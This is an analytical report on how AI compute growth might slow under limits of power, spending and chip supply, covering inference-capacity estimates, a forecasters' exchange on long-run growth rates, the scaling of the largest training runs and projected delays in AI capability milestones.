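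The physical limit on energy efficiency would affect growth under a power cap long before it affected growth under a budget cap. According to the paper, an H100 cost $30,000 in 2023 and used about $3,000 worth of electricity over five years. Cheaper manufacturing could therefore lower the cost of computing for a long time even if energy efficiency stopped improving. But even if chips were free, the total cost would fall only 11-fold, and any further savings would have to come from better efficiency or cheaper power.

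### What FLOP/s leaves out

Gains in useful work can be much larger than gains in arithmetic speed. Epoch AI estimates that agent capacity grew 4.6x while 8-bit compute grew 2.6x. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combines chip sales with a new index of performance at inference, which means running a trained model. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares chips by their memory and chip-to-chip links as well as their FLOP/s.

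The index estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at once. Each simulated request has 262,000 tokens (pieces of text) already stored in memory and about 1,000 new ones to process (*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, 2026). The result depends heavily on moving and storing the old text. The comparison is between all chips sold up to the second quarter of 2025 and all chips sold up to the second quarter of 2026, and the 90% confidence interval for the growth is 4.2x to 5.1x.

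Blackwell chips account for most of the difference. They provide about 73% of the estimated capacity for agents but only 50% of peak compute. One GB300 has eight times the agent capacity of an H200, an older chip with more memory than the H100.

These are modeled figures, and real performance can be much lower. When Epoch AI checked the index using the Kimi K3 model, a GB300 reached only about half the predicted throughput. The growth estimate could still be right, since older chips may also fall short of their predicted throughput. The index also ignores differences in software.

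A separate benchmark supports the idea that chip specifications can miss large gains. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* puts the GB300's expected work per dollar at most 1.25 times the GB200's, because it offers 1.5 times the performance at 1.2 times the cost, but the measured advantage on a large DeepSeek model was as high as 2.31 times. The GB300's larger memory allowed the work to be divided between chips more efficiently than was possible on the GB200.

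Gains of this kind are hard to project because they come when a model first fits into memory or when more chips can work together, and the same step can't be repeated with every generation. Epoch AI expects growth in agent capacity to slow. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier, less than the 4.6x growth of the total. Capacity per chip rose eightfold from the H200 to the GB300 but should rise only about 2.2-fold from the GB300 to Rubin.

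That 2.2-fold gain is close to the increase in raw speed. If Rubin is six times as fast as an H100, as Dean expected, and the GB300 is about 2.5 times as fast, then Rubin is about 2.4 times as fast as the GB300. The unusually large gap between agent capacity and FLOP/s may therefore come mostly from the switch to Blackwell. After spending levels off, agent capacity could again grow faster than FLOP/s if designers found similar improvements, but it could grow more slowly if memory stayed expensive.

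## How do the implied rates compare, and what would they mean for the largest training runs?

If efficiency gains were the only source of growth, AI compute would grow about 1.3x to 1.5x a year, whether the limit was money, electricity or silicon. Chip output has recently grown much faster, at 2.5x a year, because rising spending has paid for more production. After spending levels off, the largest training runs could grow faster than the world's total compute for a few years, but only by taking a larger share of it or running for longer.

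### The rates side by side

| Limit | Growth, yearly | Doubling time | Growth over five years | What grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed power, supercomputer trend | 1.34x | 2.4 years | 4.3x | Installed compute |
| Fixed power, chip trend | 1.40x | 2.1 years | 5.4x | Installed compute |
| Fixed yearly spending | 1.49x | 1.7 years | 7.3x | Yearly additions |
| Chip supply, wafer capacity up 15% a year | 1.55x | 1.6 years | 8.9x | Yearly additions |
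| Chip supply, Dean's forecast after 2027 | 1.69x | 1.3 years | 14x | Yearly additions |
| Chip supply, Enverus to 2030 | 1.80x | 1.2 years | 19x | Yearly additions |
| Chip supply, pace since 2024 | 2.5x | 9 months | 98x | Yearly additions |

The power rows describe installed compute, so they can't be compared directly with the others. In five years of flat spending, yearly additions would grow 7.3x, but installed compute would grow 10x to 13x, depending on how many old chips wore out. In five years of flat power, installed compute would grow only 3x to 5x, because new chips would have to replace old ones. The difference between flat spending and flat power is therefore larger at first than their long-run rates suggest.

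#### Dollars and watts

The long-run rates for dollars and power, 1.49x and 1.34x, are too close to tell apart. Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of 1.36x to 1.66x for compute per dollar, and Pilz and colleagues give one of 1.25x to 1.43x for compute per watt. If the two estimates' errors are independent, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about one time in seven even if the true rates were equal.

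Compute per watt can also grow faster than compute per dollar. In the broker Bernstein's figures for Blackwell and Rubin data centers, compute per watt grew 1.5x a year and compute per dollar only 1.38x, because a gigawatt of Rubin systems costs 17% more than one of Blackwell systems.

If the two rates are equal, a flat budget buys the same number of gigawatts each year. At Bernstein's price for Rubin, $700 billion would pay for about 15 gigawatts, half the capacity of all the world's AI data centers at the end of 2025. A spending plateau would therefore slow growth in electricity demand but not end it, and power could still become the limit later.

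#### Why chip supply looks so much faster

The 2.5x rate applies if production keeps rising, while the dollar and power rates apply if spending or electricity has stopped growing. The next table treats all three inputs the same way.

| Input | Compute growth if the input is flat | Compute growth at the input's recent pace |
|---|---|---|
| Dollars | 1.49x | 1.7 × 1.49 = 2.5x |
| Electricity | 1.34x to 1.40x | 2.0 × 1.34 to 1.40 = 2.7x to 2.8x |
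| Silicon used for AI | 1.35x | 1.85 × 1.35 = 2.5x |

The three limits imply similar growth rates under the same assumptions. The rates depend mostly on how fast the scarce input can still grow. The slower chip-supply cases, from 1.55x to 1.80x, fall between the two columns because they assume some growth in production.

### The exchange between Nesov and Dean

In the discussion under *Slowdown After 2028*, two forecasters reached almost the same long-run growth rate from different inputs. Vladimir Nesov assumed level spending and growth of 1.4x a year from compute per dollar. Romeo Dean, who wrote the AI 2027 compute forecast, multiplied 1.3x a year from chip production by 1.2x from better hardware, which gives about 1.55x.

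Dean first suspected that falling profit margins explained the difference, but, as Nesov replied, that gain would come only once. Dean then asked whether assuming flat investment was too pessimistic, and suggested allowing for inflation and economic growth.

Nesov used the dot-com boom as a guide. The largest telecom projects around 2000 cost $19–26 billion in 2025 dollars. Twenty-five years later, the biggest technology companies could afford about $80 billion of capital spending a year, three to four times as much. If spending grew similarly after an AI slowdown, a leading company in 2050 could spend $420 billion a year, three times the $140 billion he expected the largest system of 2028 to cost. He assumed the company could put two years' spending into one training system, because Nvidia releases major new hardware about every two years. That system would cost $840 billion, six times as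 much as the 2028 system.

With that much more money, the second 2,000-fold increase in compute would arrive around 2045 instead of 2050. Investment would grow about 1.1x a year on average over the period, and 1.1 × 1.4 is also about 1.55x.

Much of the extra growth comes from assuming that a company puts two years' capital budget into a system. With only one year's budget, the system's cost would triple instead of rising sixfold, and compute would grow about 1.48x a year.

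The agreement shows that a money-based forecast and a chip-based forecast can be consistent, but it is weak evidence that 1.55x is correct. All four factors are judgments, and Nesov raised his figure for investment after seeing Dean's result. Dean wasn't confident in his own numbers. He thought 1.44x (1.2 × 1.2), which is close to Nesov's starting estimate, could easily be right.

Together, the two pairs also imply a steep fall in chip prices that neither forecaster defended. If chip production grows 1.3x a year and investment only 1.1x, each dollar has to buy about 1.18x as much chip area as the year before. By 2045, a given area of chip would cost about one-fifteenth as much as in 2028. Nesov doubts that the cost per unit of area will fall at all, because wafers are becoming more complicated to make.

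Another comment in the discussion gives forecasts that fit together better, with chip area per dollar growing about 1.1x a year and compute per unit of area growing 1.25x. With Nesov's 1.1x for investment, chip production would grow 1.21x a year and compute 1.51x. The total of roughly 1.5x therefore doesn't depend on the exact split, but it does depend on investment growing about 10% a year for nearly two decades.

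Nesov doesn't expect that growth to be smooth. He imagines a painful contraction in the early 2030s, followed by faster growth from a lower level. The calculation assumes no transformative advance in AI before 2045, which he considers possible but not especially likely.

Dean's factors describe the world's chip output, while Nesov's describe one company's largest system. The two grow at the same rate only if that system's share of the world's chips stays constant.

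### What a single training run depends on

The compute available to a training run is roughly

world's operational compute × developer's share × portion of its chips in the run × length of the run.

Nesov assumes real runs reach 40% of the chips' rated speed. The three factors after world compute can all rise during a plateau, but a share can't exceed 100%, and a run that takes too long produces an outdated model.

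#### OpenAI's and Anthropic's share of the world's compute

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that five leading developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents of compute at the end of 2025, including rented capacity. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's operational compute at about 16 million H100-equivalents, assuming that chips take three months to go into service. The five developers therefore used a little under 40% of it.

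The table compares OpenAI and Anthropic with the world total. Its 2024 figure for Anthropic comes from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), and its 2024 world figure uses the same three-month delay.

| | End of 2024, H100-equivalents | End of 2025, H100-equivalents | Growth | Share of world, 2024 | Share of world, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World, operational | 5 million | 16 million | 3.2x | | |
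| OpenAI | 386,000 | 1,743,000 | 4.5x | 8% | 11% |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 5.7x | 4% | 7% |
| Both | 595,000 | 2,933,000 | 4.9x | 12% | 18% |

The increase in OpenAI's and Anthropic's shares is less certain than the table suggests. OpenAI's figures come from the electrical capacity it disclosed. When Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's compute from cloud spending instead, it got 506,000 in 2024 and 1.64 million in 2025, which is 3.2x growth, the same as the world's. Anthropic's 5.7x compares a 2024 estimate based on cloud spending with a 2025 estimate based on an OpenAI memo about Anthropic's power capacity. Anthropic's reported cloud spending grew only 2.7x, from $2.5 billion to $6.8 billion.

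Both companies nevertheless seem likely to gain share in 2026. OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on compute, roughly three times as much as in 2025. Epoch AI cites outside forecasts that each company will have 5–6 gigawatts by the end of the year, which would mean their compute grows about 4x for another year.

That pace can't last long. In Epoch AI's illustration, the two companies start with 20% of the world's compute and grow 4x a year while the total grows 3x, so their share reaches roughly 80% within five years. To keep growing 4x a year after that, they would need the world's total to grow as fast. With compute per dollar improving 1.49x a year, spending would have to rise 2.7x a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach about $7 trillion in 2029, which Epoch AI thinks would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

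#### How long runs could outgrow the total

A spending plateau would use up this room for growth faster. If OpenAI had 11% of the world's compute when spending leveled off and its share then rose to 40%, its compute would grow 3.7x relative to the world's. The 40% figure is the top of the range in the *International AI Safety Report*.

OpenAI could also give more of its chips to one run. In 2025 it divided its compute about evenly between serving customers and research and development (R&D), according to Epoch AI. Experiments take up most of the R&D compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes in one calculation that training uses a tenth of R&D compute. If a year's worth of that training compute went to one run lasting three and a half months, the run would occupy about 17% of OpenAI's chips. Raising this share to 50% would multiply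 the run's compute by 2.9 but leave less for experiments.

Runs would probably get longer too, as Nesov expects. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date, and a run can use only the chips and methods available when it starts. Starting earlier gives the run more time but worse chips and methods. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g per year, the best length is 1 ÷ g years, so slower improvement favors longer runs.

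OpenAI's compute has grown about 4x a year, and Whitfill and colleagues estimate that better algorithms make each unit of training compute about 3.5x as effective each year. The best length is then

1 ÷ (ln 4 + ln 3.5) = 0.38 years,

or about four and a half months. If compute growth fell to 1.49x, it would rise to about seven months, or to 16 months if algorithmic progress slowed in proportion. Going from three and a half months to seven would double a run's compute.

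| Factor | At the start | Later | One-time gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's share of world compute | 11% | 40% | 3.7x |
| Portion of its chips in the run | 17% | 50% | 2.9x |
| Length of the run | 3.5 months | 7 months | 2x |
| All three | | | about 21x |

A 21-fold gain, combined with the growth in installed compute early in a spending plateau, could keep the largest runs growing at their recent pace of 5x a year for a little under three years. After that, they would grow only as fast as the world's compute. At 1.49x a year, a 100-fold increase would take more than 11 years, compared with less than three at 5x.

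Even three years may be optimistic. If OpenAI and Anthropic each reached 40% of the world's compute, only a fifth would remain for Google, Meta and everyone else. A developer that moved chips from serving customers to training would also lose revenue just when outside funding had become harder to get.

Data centers already planned would allow larger training runs for a while. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. A seven-month, 8-bit training run on the whole site, at 40% of rated speed, would use about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, roughly 100 times the estimate for Grok 4, the largest known run.

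### From slower compute to slower AI progress

Whitfill and colleagues estimate how much a slowdown in compute growth would delay advances in AI capabilities. They measure capabilities by time horizon, a metric from the research organization METR, where one of them works. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. From 2019 to 2025, the 50% time horizon for software tasks doubled about every seven months.

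#### The model

The time horizon in the model depends on effective training compute, which is training compute C multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A. Efficiency improves through experiments that use compute E:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

The exponent λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. If E grows steadily, A eventually grows at λ/β times E's growth rate. Slower compute growth therefore reduces progress through both smaller training runs and fewer experiments.

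The time horizon and OpenAI's R&D compute both grew exponentially between 2018 and 2025. From this, the researchers infer a power law in which the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of R&D compute. Under this law, if compute doubles half as often, the time horizon does too.

To check the power law, the researchers compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members share nearly the same algorithms. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation between models of the same family on the same benchmark, and 95% after adjusting for differences in how efficiently the models used their training compute. With algorithms held constant, ten times the compute gave a time horizon about 2.8 times as long. The test covers only two families, and the researchers estimated most of the time horizons from other benchmarks.

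#### The delays

To project OpenAI's compute, the researchers used the company's spending forecast to 2030, as reported by The Information in September 2025, and assumed that compute per dollar keeps improving at its 2018–2025 rate. Under these assumptions, OpenAI's compute would grow at about its past pace until around 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

| Milestone | Delay compared with the past trend |
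|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% success | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% success | 4 years, from 2029 to 2033 |
| One-month tasks, 80% success | 7 years |
| One-week tasks, 50% success, with diminishing returns to compute | 7 years |

Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them happens after the slowdown. A working month is about two doublings longer than a working week, and those two doublings add two years to the delay. Each doubling after the slowdown therefore takes roughly 19 months instead of seven.

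The researchers note that OpenAI's compute and time horizons grew at nearly the same rate, so in their model the two have the same doubling time. A doubling every 19 months means compute grows about 1.6x a year. The delays are rounded, so the implied rate could be anywhere from 1.4x to 1.9x. Still, the forecast is close to what would happen if OpenAI's budget leveled off around 2029.

#### The assumption behind them

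The long delays depend mainly on the assumption that compute, not research labor, limits algorithmic progress. That assumption rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that progress accelerates without more hardware.

If compute growth falls to 1.49x a year, the growth of time horizons depends heavily on whether algorithmic progress slows too. If it slows in proportion, time horizons double about every 21 months. If algorithms keep improving at the current 3.5x a year, the researchers' own slope gives a doubling about every 11 months.

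When the researchers tested a version in which human research also contributes to progress, halving compute growth reduced progress by about 45% instead of 50%. But that version still leaves out AI systems doing research, the possibility that would change the forecast most.

Progress may also respond slowly to a change in compute. In their model, the researchers assume that algorithmic progress adjusts almost immediately, because they calculate that most of the adjustment takes only months when compute grows quickly. The adjustment would take longer under a plateau. A commenter on Nesov's post guesses, with low confidence, that the rate of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve if companies stopped adding compute and staff altogether.

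Recent data on another measure also cast doubt on strict proportionality. The Epoch AI index of model capabilities has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Over the whole period, the dashboard shows a single trend of 5x a year for training compute. Although the index does not measure the time horizon, a new training method seems to have sped up progress without a matching rise in compute growth. Another such method could offset part of a slowdown, though nobody can plan when one will appear.

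#### OpenAI's plans in 2026

OpenAI has raised its spending plans substantially since the forecast. In February, *OpenAI expects $600 bn in compute spending through 2030 ahead of IPO* (Business Standard, 2026) reported a target of roughly $600 billion. In July, *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026) reported an increase to $750 billion. An investor presentation from the same month gives $856 billion, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026).

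Even the largest plan implies a slowdown. To go from spending $50 billion in 2026 to a total of $856 billion by 2030, OpenAI would need to increase its spending about 1.65x a year, assuming a constant growth rate. With compute per dollar rising 1.49x a year, its compute would grow about 2.5x a year, below the 4x of 2024 and 2025. Under the $600 billion plan, compute would grow about 2.2x a year.

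These totals include compute for serving customers, while the time-horizon forecast covers only R&D. A blog post quoting a press report, Instapundit's *HEY, BIG SPENDER*, puts R&D spending at just over $25 billion in 2026, $121 billion in 2028, slightly more in 2029 and less than $100 billion in 2030. (The post says "$100 million" for 2030, evidently a slip.) Spending would more than double each year until 2028 and then level off.

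If compute per dollar grows 1.49x a year, R&D compute would grow about 3.3x a year until 2028, 1.5x in 2029 and no more than about 1.2x in 2030. This supports the forecast's timing, and growth ends up even slower than the 1.6x implied by the delays. But the source is weak, and the R&D figures probably predate the July plan, because they appear with a 2030 revenue forecast of about $275 billion. That is close to the February figure, while the July presentation expects $350 billion.

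Other revisions suggest that the slowdown could come a little later. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds 111 billion to its cash burn forecast* reports that between the third quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI raised its forecast cash burn from $47 billion to $85 billion for 2028 and from $8 billion to $51 billion for 2029. Cash burn also depends on revenue, so not all of the increase is compute. If R&D received its full share of the increase from $600 billion to $856 billion, its compute would be 43% higher, equal to about 11 months of growth at 1.49x a year.

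OpenAI still has to finance the plan. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* reports that the company expects $840 billion in revenue from 2026 through 2030, less than its compute bill alone. The $122 billion it raised in March could run out in 2028, the year the R&D figures stop rising quickly. If investors then provided less than OpenAI needs, its compute growth would slow sooner than either the 2025 forecast or the 2026 plans assume.
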